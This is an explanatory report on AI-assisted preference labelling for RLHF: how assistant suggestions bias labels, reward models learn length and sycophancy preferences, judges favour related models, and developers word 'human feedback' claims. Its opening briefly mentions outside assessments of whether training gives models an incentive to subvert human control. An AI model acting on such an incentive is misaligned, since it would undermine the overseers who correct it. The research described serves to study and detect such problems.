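The assessors' tasks also focus on things other than label records. Goodfire analyses the insides of models, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on selected alignment evaluations, with transcripts and safety documents. Apollo Research's task is the closest to label records. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of its four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, and OpenAI has promised "relevant training data" for this question. Preference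 labels could be relevant to it, but they aren't among the four areas.

Transluce could still ask OpenAI for the full annotation records for 1,000 randomly chosen preference labels, which would be a small request. It can request more access as it goes, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If OpenAI refused, readers would at least know that outsiders can't check the labels.

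## Debugging reward models trained on mixed labels

A developer notices that a new reward model scores long answers above short ones, even when the extra text adds nothing. People sometimes do want a fuller answer, and in those cases the model is right to prefer it. Whether the developer should train the tendency away, and how, depends on where it came from.

### Six causes of one symptom

| Possible cause | What would point to it | Records needed |
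|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer long answers | Unassisted raters also choose them more often than not | Which labels are assisted |
| The assistant prefers them | Labels lean towards long answers only where the assistant recommended them | Each suggestion, and when the rater saw it |
| The guidelines reward detail | The lean starts with a new version of the guidelines | Guideline version for each label |
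| The pairs are unrepresentative | The long answers came mostly from a stronger model, or a filter removed pairs that a short answer had won | Which model wrote each answer, the filter's rule, the discarded rows |
| A program stored the labels wrongly | Scores contradict the comments beside them | The original scores and comments |
| Training exaggerates a small lean | The reward model leans further than the labels do | The final labels and the training settings |

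Several of these causes can operate at once, and comparing the chosen and rejected answers isn't enough to tell them apart. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, sorted their preference data by task and found that the longer answer was the better one in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. The share was highest for summaries, even though the criteria for summaries included conciseness. Completeness came first among those criteria, so the guidelines may be responsible, but the raters' own taste or the choice of pairs may be too.

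*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) notes that chosen answers are generally longer than rejected ones and attributes this to human raters who prefer detail. That explanation is natural, but it can be relied on only if the raters worked without AI assistance.

### Indifferent raters, biased labels

Suppose raters who work alone pick the longer answer 50% of the time, so they have no preference about length. An assistant recommends the longer answer in 70% of pairs. In 40% of labels the rater copies the recommendation, and in the other 60% the rater decides independently. The longer answer then wins

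0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.58,

or 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap that predicts 58% is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model has learned a preference for length that no rater holds.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding an equal number of unassisted labels lowers the longer answer's share to 54% and the gap to 0.16.

Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a reward gap of 0.32, which means the longer answer wins 58 times in 100. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. With the standard penalty, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.32/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, the odds become about 25 to 1, so the trained model writes the long answer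 96% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the labels.

### Fitting with an assistance indicator

If the log holds every suggestion, the developer can add one term to the formula:

P(longer answer chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(g + c × s)))

Here g is the reward gap between the longer and the shorter answer, and c is the strength of a suggestion's influence on the rater. The indicator s is 1 if the assistant recommended the longer answer, −1 if it recommended the shorter one, and 0 if the rater saw no suggestion.

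In the example, raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time when the assistant recommends it (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) and 30% of the time when it recommends the shorter one. So g + c equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and g − c equals about −0.85, which gives g = 0 and c = 0.85. The developer removes the preference for length by scoring answers with g alone and dropping c.

This works because the assistant sometimes recommended the shorter answer. If it had recommended the longer one every time, s would always be 1 and the developer could estimate only the sum g + c. The developer would then need some unassisted labels, preferably from a randomly chosen control sample.

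The correction can also remove the effect of good advice. If a rater switched to answer A after the assistant pointed out that the fix in answer B fails on an empty list, the extra term accounts for part of that switch, so the reward model learns less about broken code from the label. A developer who values accurate labels over independent ones might therefore apply the correction only to questions of taste.

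Developers who have no such records tend to correct for length uniformly. Ye and colleagues' method penalises any correlation between the reward and features such as length or tone. They designed it partly because older methods need training data annotated for these features, and preference datasets rarely are. This is convenient, but a penalty on length treats a rater's wish for a complete answer the same as an assistant's habit of favouring long ones.

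Correcting a reward model's length bias can substantially increase other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a 2025 study of two such corrections, one that balanced the training data and one that split the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

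### Training with and without a group of labels

A more direct test is to leave the suspect labels out. The developer trains one reward model on all the labels, a second without the assisted labels, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen labels. The third model controls for any change caused by having less data. If the preference for length fades only in the second model, the assisted labels are the likely source. The test needs only one field marking the assisted rows, but it takes several training runs.

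It is even better to keep the same pairs and change only the labels. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes MultiPref, a dataset from the research institute Ai2 of more than 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. A developer can train on the same pairs twice, once with each set of labels, so a difference in the results can't come from the choice of pairs.

To find the best mixture of human and AI labels, Ai2's researchers used the double labels to train reward models on various mixtures. They then fitted a formula that predicted a mixture's score on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, from the kinds of items people had labeled. The best mixture outperformed the all-human set with only about 37% human labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. These results concern AI labels, and GPT-4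 is now several generations old, so they can't be used to predict how assisted labels would perform. The same design would work equally well for assisted labels, with unassisted and assisted raters judging the same pairs.

Huang and colleagues traced 1.45 million training problems to 20 original sources, then asked what each source contributed. They argue that nobody can isolate the effect of a single training item, because reinforcement learning entangles it with all the others. So they trained a separate model on each source, always from the same starting model, and compared each trained model with the starting model item by item. An item is learnable if only the trained model solves it, too easy if both solve it, and too hard if neither does. If only the starting model solves it, that suggests training did damage.

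They used these results to repair an existing dataset, replacing its leaked benchmark questions with learnable problems from a source that later datasets had rarely used. The repaired version gave the best overall results of the six datasets they tested. The datasets differed much more when tested on a larger model. The standard deviation of their average scores was 0.59 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.17 points for one with 8 billion. A developer who debugs on a small model to save money could therefore easily miss a difference that matters in the large one. These problems have checkable answers, unlike most preference labels, but the approach applies to any dataset whose rows have a known source.

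### Errors that more raters can't outvote

Copying suggestions can make the majority label less accurate even when every rater becomes more accurate. The five independent raters in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 83.7% of the time.

Now give them an assistant that is right on 80% of items. Each rater copies it with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. On items where the assistant is right, a rater is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the majority of five is right 98.6% of the time. On items where it is wrong, a rater is right only if they ignore it and judge correctly, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the majority is right 13.8% of the time. Overall the majority is right in

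0.8 × 98.6% + 0.2 × 13.8% = 81.6%

of cases. Each rater's own accuracy has risen from 70% to 76%, while the accuracy of their majority has fallen by about two points.

Hiring more raters makes this worse:

| Raters per item | Majority right, unassisted | Majority right, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% |

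A majority vote cancels mistakes that different raters make on different items, but assisted raters share a source of mistakes. When the assistant is wrong about an item, most raters will probably be wrong too, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely, until the vote reproduces the assistant's answer.

Where the errors fall affects a reward model even more than how many there are. With five assisted raters, about 94% of the errors in the majority label fall on the 20% of items where the assistant is wrong. If those items share a feature, such as a long answer with a confident tone, the reward model will learn that feature as though people preferred it. Errors scattered at random would weaken the signal but wouldn't teach the model any particular preference.

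Keeping only the items on which all five raters agree doesn't remove these errors. Among unanimous labels, 8.4% are wrong when the raters had AI assistance, compared with 1.4% when they didn't.

The same raters and assistant would produce more accurate labels if the raters judged alone and the project then counted the assistant's suggestion as an extra vote. If everyone's errors are independent, the best rule gives the assistant's vote about 1.6 times the weight of a rater's, so it can overturn a 3–2 majority but not a 4–1 majority. The final label is then right 88.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% when raters see the suggestion first. The 88.1% figure would be lower if people and the assistant found the same items hard, as they often do.

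### Influence functions

The tests so far require the developer to suspect a group of labels. Influence functions instead rank individual labels by how much harm they do. They estimate how the reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if training gave one label slightly more weight:

influence of label d = −∇L(trusted set)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

The last term, ∇ℓ(d), is the gradient of the label's training loss, and training on the label moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. The first term is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would increase the error on the trusted set.

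These gradients are very large in a language model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compressed each one from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 labels took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took about 90 seconds.

The test used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour the longer answer. The trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. Given a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80% of the time. In a similar test with labels that favoured flattery, it did so 71% of the time. Other ranking methods did so about 60% of the time.

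The method also found errors in original labels that nobody had flipped. People re-examined the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random. This makes it a good way to choose which labels to recheck. But deleting everything it flags would discard many correct labels, since 38 of the 100 were correct and the other 15 were ties.

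The results depend heavily on the trusted set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from HelpSteer2, a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The method also judges labels by the trusted set's preferences, so if the preferred answers there are short, it will flag labels for favouring length even where length was useful. And if raters built the trusted set with the same assistant, labels that copy the assistant's mistakes may look helpful. Unassisted labels from the same project are the safest choice.

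An influence score ranks a label by its effect, so the developer still needs the log to see which labels were assisted. Suppose 40% of all labels are assisted, but 70 of the 100 most harmful ones are. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, so the assistant is a likely cause. If about 40 of the 100 are assisted, the developer should check the guidelines or the choice of pairs first.

### Naming what a reward model rewards

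A developer can check for length because it is easy to measure. Several recent methods are meant to name tendencies that have no obvious measure.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model built on a rubric of named behaviours. Fitting the model to preference labels gives each behaviour a coefficient, which is positive if the labels reward that behaviour. In one test, the labels came from Google's Gemma model, which judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the coefficient for sycophancy was positive. A developer who had read only the constitution would have wrongly ruled out the labels as a cause of sycophancy.

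The same work tests a simple repair that forbids positive coefficients for undesirable behaviours and negative ones for desirable behaviours. This made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The constraint prevents the fault without identifying its cause, which is often good enough, but it applies only to behaviours that the rubric lists.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features without using a rubric, and each feature has a weight in the final score. One feature with a positive weight responds to text that offers guidance and support. The passages that activate it include friendly sign-offs that invite the user to ask about anything else. A developer who sees this can check whether the reward model gives higher scores for help or for politeness.

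Other researchers look for raters' reasons in the labels themselves. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer which features led raters to their choice in each comparison. GPT-4o picked one of five options in each of five areas, such as clarity or conciseness for style. These features are useful for describing the chosen answers, but they don't reliably explain why raters chose them, because GPT-4o would supply a reason even if a rater had copied the assistant without reading anything.

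These methods can show what the labels reward, such as flattery, but not whether that preference came from the raters or the AI assistant. To find that out, the developer has to compare assisted and unassisted labels.

### When the judge is related to the assistant

After a repair, developers often have an AI judge compare the new model's answers with the old one's. That can hide the fault if the judge and the assistant are related models, because the judge may share the preferences that caused it.

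Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three "teacher" models judge the students against one another. Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is.

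For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, this score means each judge preferred its own student in about 62% of comparisons instead of 50%. The students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, so it doesn't occur with every pair of models.

Further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers varied how closely teacher and judge were related:

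| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

A model's version matters as well as its maker, so a developer can't choose a safe judge from a label record that contains only "GPT".

Students in these tests learned by imitating their teacher's answers. In the variant closest to preference labeling, the teacher only chose the better of two answers, and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to about 53 wins in 100 for the judge's own student. Assisted labels would probably leak even less, since people overrule some suggestions. But developers often act on differences of two or three points, so even a small leak could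 make a failed repair look successful.

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students, so they weren't recognising them. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no share below which it was safe to ignore.

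In a comparison of judges' choices with human choices, asking the judge to be fair didn't help. Measuring its bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting for it cut a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Using an unrelated judge is simpler, but the developer has to know which models helped produce the labels.

### The worst answers with the best scores

A documented fault in the UltraFeedback dataset shows how much can depend on one extra column. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced the dataset, which contains four GPT-4 ratings of each answer, a written critique and an overall score. The developers of the chatbot Zephyr used the overall score to decide which answer to label "chosen".

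In late 2023 the team at Argilla, which makes the labeling tool, sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by overall score and read the answers at the top. Many were bad, with very negative critiques but an overall score of 10, the highest possible. The bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) explained that answers with a score of 1 or less had ended up with 10 or another high score.

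To avoid reading tens of thousands of critiques, the team used a sentiment classifier to find high scores paired with negative critiques. It flagged about 1,800 suspect cases. This count is rough because the classifier made obvious mistakes, such as rating a critique 99% positive when it began by saying the answer hadn't followed the instruction. Argilla later put the number of affected items at about 2,000, or some 3% of the dataset's prompts.

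Only 3% of the labels were reversed, but the reversal turned some of the worst answers into the chosen ones. Labels that contradict a reward model's predictions also change it most during training, so even this small share can do disproportionate harm.

The written critique showed that GPT-4 had judged correctly and that the error came afterwards. Without it, a user would have seen only a poor answer marked as chosen, which could have resulted from bad judgment by GPT-4, an odd guideline or noise.

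Argilla then used the average of the four ratings instead of the overall score. This changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases, far more than the fault can explain, so GPT-4's overall score and its average rating often favored different answers even where the fault was absent. *Helpful or Safe?* makes the related point that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, reducing four ratings to a single verdict forces a choice between values.

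Training on the new labels produced Notus, a model that differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on one benchmark, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored slightly lower on another, 7.30 against 7.34. Changing half the labels, including the plainly wrong ones, barely changed the scores on these standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have found the fault.

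### Test questions in the training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models trained on only about 80,000 carefully selected pairs and reports that one of the models held first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert later found that some of the training prompts overlapped with the benchmark.

Lambert, posting as natolambert, published the script and the results in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script looked for runs of at least seven words that a Skywork prompt shared with a RewardBench prompt. It listed 673 matches, 530 of them in the benchmark's mathematics and programming sections.

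Each preference pair in Skywork's data had a field naming its source dataset. Checking the six sources one by one with the script showed that the problem was in Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts written by Meta's Llama 3.1. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from that source, about 6% of the total, and released a second version. Without the source field, the matching rows could still have been found, but nobody could have seen that they shared an origin or warned other users of that source.

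Magpie's prompts come from giving a language model an empty conversation and having it generate the user's question. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the model then reproduced. Some of the benchmark's prompts had come from popular training sets. Confirming whether Llama was trained on them would require Meta's own records.

Huang and colleagues found the same kind of overlap on a larger scale when they compared their 1.45 million problems with 14 mathematics benchmarks. Using a strict threshold of 90% similarity, they counted 36,148 leaked items, including light rewrites of test questions that a search for identical wording could miss. Several datasets had included a benchmark among their sources, which a lineage record would have revealed immediately.

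### Is held-out performance enough?

A developer might object that the origin of the labels doesn't matter if the reward model accurately predicts held-out labels and people like the chatbot it trains.

The usual held-out test set is a random part of the same dataset, so it shares the dataset's faults. In the example with indifferent raters, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer correctly predicts 58% of new labels from the same workflow, while one that ignores length predicts 50%. The faulty model therefore scores higher on this test, though the two would tie on unassisted labels.

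Kutalev and Markoff found that such a test can be misleading. They balanced their training data so that the shorter answer was better as often as the longer one. On held-out pairs from the same data where the shorter answer was better, their reward model beat chance in nine of ten kinds of task. On such pairs of answers from the model they wanted to train, its accuracy was at or below chance in eight of the ten, and for summaries it fell from 59% to 34%. The change in the answers was enough to bring back the preference for length, so the labels' origin wasn't the problem here.

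Public benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties, but the Skywork case shows how test questions can leak into the training data. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee a useful reward model. *RewardBench 2* acknowledges that better evaluation hasn't brought matching gains when developers use reward models for training. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* argues that readers can't tell whether reward models are useful at all without a test of the models trained with them.

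An independent test uses fresh prompts, answers from the final model and raters who worked without the assistant. If a reward model does well on such a test, its developer has little reason to search through old logs. But the developer still needs provenance records to know that the test labels are independent. And if the model fails, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether to replace the assistant, rewrite the guidelines or collect different pairs.

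## When feedback can be called human judgment

Developers have to decide what to call their labels as well as how to test them. "This model was trained on human feedback" sounds like a plain description of a procedure, but its appeal rests on an argument:

- People entered the labels.
- The labels express those people's judgment.
- That judgment is independent of the model in training.
- So the model answers to human judgment.

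Roughly, a model depends on people's judgment if it would have turned out differently had they judged differently. A model trained on the clicks of raters who copy a chatbot's choices does not meet this condition, because the raters would have clicked the same way whatever they thought of the answers.

### People entered the labels

This is the easiest condition to check, but many rows that developers call human don't meet it. People labelled only about a third of the pairs in the RLHFlow pool, and some of those pairs came from Reddit votes on separate comments.

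Whether a label still counts as human judgment after a program processes it depends on what the program takes as input. Programs process nearly all raters' answers, and nobody thinks that averaging five scores makes a label less human. HelpSteer3's merging rule uses only raters' scores, so the merged label changes if enough raters change their scores. A filter that checks each label against a reward model's prediction, as Skywork's did, makes the result depend partly on a prediction that no person made.

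Assisted labels pass this step easily. R17, who switched to answer A after reading the assistant's note, passes because they clicked A. A rater who copies every suggestion would pass just as easily, so the step proves very little.

### The labels express their judgment

Copying an AI's label doesn't seem to count as human judgment, but one could reasonably argue that relying on a good source is also a judgment. A doctor who trusts a blood test, for example, still makes the diagnosis.

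A doctor who uses a test still combines its result with an examination and the patient's history. A rater who always defers to the assistant has made only one judgment, that the assistant is usually right, and applies it to every label. Those labels add no information about the answers beyond what was already in the assistant's suggestions.

R17 is a harder case because R17 reread B before switching. The label expresses R17's judgment if R17 would have rejected a bad note. No log can establish that for a single label, but a project can plant wrong suggestions and measure how often its raters reject them.

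### The judgment is independent of the model in training

Sometimes the AI that assists raters is the same model being trained. In the search project described earlier, that model analyzed the user's query, and raters read its analysis before judging its answers.

Such a loop can strengthen a preference that no rater holds. In the earlier example, raters who were indifferent to length copied an assistant 40% of the time, and training on their labels could produce a model that wrote the long answer 96% of the time. Suppose this model becomes the next assistant and recommends long answers just as often. The longer answer, which won 58% of the time before, now wins

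0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.68,

or 68% of the time. The labels that raters decide alone keep the share from ever passing 70%, but most of the damage has happened by then.

A confident answer can sway raters even when they have no assistant, but this does not entirely remove their independence, because the answer is what they are supposed to judge. An assistant's note affects their independence more because it already contains a judgment of the answer. Similarly, a student's essay is meant to impress the examiner, but the mark means much less if the student also writes the examiner's notes on the essay.

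Using an assistant from another company would break the loop, as long as the two models have different preferences. But the new model would then be trained partly on the preferences of the other company's model, which aren't human judgment either.

### So the model answers to human judgment

Even if the labels are human and independent, training still has to pass their content on to the model. Wu tested this by randomly reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's older dataset before training reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved only when Wu reversed between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the reward model.

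The random experiment probably understates the harm that assistance could do. It seems to show that suggestions may switch a few labels in a hundred while the model still reflects the rest. But Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. The gap largely survived when these were the clearest cases and nearly disappeared when they were the closest calls, on which raters also have the least reason to resist a suggestion.

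Training figures may not reveal that labels have stopped reflecting human judgment. Wu reversed half of the labels at random, which left no preferences in them. Wu used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored its picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks were no better than random ones. Yet the faulty model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always above the highest of eight. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that a model reflects anyone's preferences.

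### What are raters for?

How much independence a label needs depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers often mix. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, so that their choice gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the choice is correct.

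Coyne doesn't discuss AI assistance, but the three roles lead to very different conclusions about it. Two comparisons illustrate this. In the first, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the two answers give different numbers. In the second, a user asks whether their country should bring back conscription. Answer A argues in favour, while answer B sets out both sides and declines to choose.

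#### Extending the designers' judgment

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences". Coyne notes that applicants for the rating work were at a disadvantage if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

If the raters' job is to choose as the designers would, assistance on the conscription question may be harmless or even useful. Suppose company policy is that the chatbot shouldn't take sides. An assistant that reminds raters of the policy makes them more likely to pick B, as the designers would. The designers can check this by labelling a few hundred items themselves and seeing whether assisted raters match their labels more often than unassisted raters do.

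The dose question is different because the designers presumably want the correct dose, not a copy of their own guess. Coyne points out that when designers' preferences refer to an outside standard, they should choose raters for their ability to track that standard. The assistant should likewise be good at finding the correct dose, and its familiarity with company policy doesn't matter.

#### Supplying evidence

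A preference label on a dosage question is useful evidence if it is likely to be right, and an assistant that quotes the official dosage table can make that more likely. But assistance reduces the number of independent judgments. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, and each of five raters is right 70% of the time. If all five independently choose A, the odds that A is right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five copied one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and adding fifty more raters who copied it would not change them. A developer could fairly call the copied labels accurate, but shouldn't count them as five independent opinions.

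Labels on answers about conscription might be evidence of what the public wants from a chatbot. The finding is then the share of people who prefer each answer, so there is no correct answer for the assistant to help raters find. If the assistant recommends B and the share choosing B rises from 60% to 80%, all 20 points are error, just as they would be if a pollster had told people what to answer. A random sample of unassisted labels can still be used to correct the estimate.

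#### Exercising authority

Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on raters' votes, so raters have no authority on that question for AI assistance to undermine.

Coyne argues that deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy requires authority. A lone crowdworker lacks it, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to their having it. Coyne likens such a group to a "mini-legislature". If the developer's assistant steers the group's choices, the decision returns to the developer, who was supposed to have given it up. Coyne similarly argues that selecting raters for agreement with the designers and overriding them when they deviate both suppress the independence on which authority depends.

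Legislators also have advisers, but they can choose them, dismiss them and hear the other side. An AI assistant would be easier to defend if raters chose it themselves and it argued both sides, although seeing both arguments still skewed participants' ratings in Palta and colleagues' study.

Statistical correction doesn't help here the way it does with a poll. An analyst may estimate that 60% of the group would have chosen B without advice, but that estimate is not a decision by the group.

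#### One label, several roles

A rater who picks the better of two answers usually weighs facts, tone and policy together. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately and designing each collection for the raters' role in it. A project could then provide an assistant for checking doses and withhold it for political questions. The project would need different raters or separate sessions, because someone who has just read the assistant's assessment of the facts can't easily set it aside when judging the tone.

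### Unassisted labels are no pure baseline

Defenders of AI assistance reasonably reply that a rater working alone sometimes has no judgment for the assistant to displace, though the case against assistance depends on there being one.

Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which people give when they have no opinion but have to enter something. Constructed preferences come next. People assemble these on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so they carry some information about values but change with the context. At the other end are genuine preferences, which tend to stay stable over time, survive rewording and fit the person's other views. (Ghafouri and colleagues treat faults in the task itself, or a careless reading of it, as a separate category.)

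An analysis of PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, found 44 cases in which the same rater scored an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The analysis selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

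A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view for 18.6% of prompts, a finding that also comes from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and treating a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering by consistency makes the labels stricter. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unclear whether such filtering improves a reward model.

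This result is weaker evidence of missing opinions than the repeated greetings are, because the filter doesn't use repeated items. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of that rater's scores. Suppose three prompts about drugs really do differ in danger. A rater who therefore scores them 90, 60 and 30 counts as less consistent than an otherwise similar rater who scores all three 90. The filter may therefore remove people who draw distinctions along with people who have no view. Still, the result shows that the "human" majority can depend on which unassisted raters a project keeps.

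An unassisted label isn't necessarily the true one, and a rater comparing two greetings may have no preference for an AI suggestion to displace. But if that rater follows the suggestion, the label reflects only the assistant's view and isn't a human judgment. Letting raters answer "no preference", which HelpSteer3's scale didn't allow, would be more honest than supplying them with a preference.

A consistency test also cannot certify assisted labels as human judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items after the first showing. A rater who copies the assistant would get a perfect score if the assistant made the same suggestion both times, so an assisted project has to repeat the items without the suggestion.

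### Can advice make a choice more one's own?

A choice made with better evidence can be more fully the chooser's own than one made without it. R17 wants code that works, and at first thought B worked. If R17 then tried B's fix on an empty list and saw it fail, the label A fits R17's standard better than B would have. The note gave R17 new information without changing that standard.

Advice can also change the standard a person judges by. A note that praises A as "more thorough" might lead someone who normally wants short answers to reward length. The two kinds of change can feel the same to the person judging. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they explained their choice by differences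 that didn't exist.

Noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. In Wu's study, some participants described the swapped answers in a questionnaire afterwards, even though they had missed most of the swaps during the task. A rater who says "I read the note, but the decision was mine" may be sincere, but the statement is weak evidence that the note didn't influence the decision.

An experiment can show better than introspection whether the fact or the recommendation changed raters' choices. A project could show some raters only the fact, here the output of a test run on an empty list, without the recommendation. If they choose A about as often as raters who read the full note, the fact is probably responsible. If far fewer do, much of the effect comes from the recommendation. Jain and colleagues found that evidence alone helped raters without making them over-rely on the assistant,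 which suggests that the difference between the two groups can be large. The test works better for questions about code and doses than for questions about conscription, where people often disagree about how much each fact should count.

### How developers word the claim

Companies claim less in their recent documents than the phrase "human feedback" suggests, mainly because they write so little about raters. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company aims for the values in Claude's constitution, which it wrote. Extension fits this best among Coyne's roles.

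The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning but not human feedback. It too names a company standard, the "guidelines and model policies we've set". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union's disclosure rules, lists "human-generated text", synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and data that OpenAI and its vendors create. It has no entry for preference labels or for what raters see while judging.

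Other companies do mention human preferences or rewards, but only briefly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from 2025, lists "human-preference data", a phrase that would fit HelpSteer3's labels, Skywork's labels and labels that an annotator simply copied from a chatbot. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* refers to "human and synthetic reward signals", which at least indicates a mixture, but a reader can't tell whether an AI-assisted label would count as human or synthetic.

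Outside assessments don't necessarily reveal whether an AI advised the raters. The *Google Transparency Report*, an assessment of the company's openness by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, includes a question about how a developer acquires its data. Its rules count human preferences between model-written answers as both human annotation and model-generated data, so an ordinary preference dataset is classified the same way with or without AI assistance.

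None of these phrases is false. A problem arises when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match what they do, which Coyne calls misattribution. Suppose a chatbot takes a harmful political position and its developer replies that people preferred it. Some of the responsibility then appears to shift to the raters. But if the developer's own assistant had recommended that position to them, most of the responsibility should have stayed with the developer.

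### Wording that the records can support

A developer can avoid misattribution by matching each claim to its records:

| Claim | What the records have to contain |
|---|---|
| "A person approved each label" | Who submitted each final label, and a history with no later change by a program |
| "A person chose each label after seeing an AI's advice" | The same, plus the advice and the time it appeared |
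| "Raters chose before seeing the AI's advice" | A first choice with an earlier time than the advice, kept as the final label |
| "Raters chose without our assistant" | "None shown" on every label |
| "Raters chose without AI" | The same, plus supervision that rules out a phone or a second computer |
| "Wrong advice rarely misleads our raters" | Error rates on planted or known mistakes, with and without the advice |
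| "Unassisted raters reach the same result" | A random unassisted control sample, its size and the margin of error |

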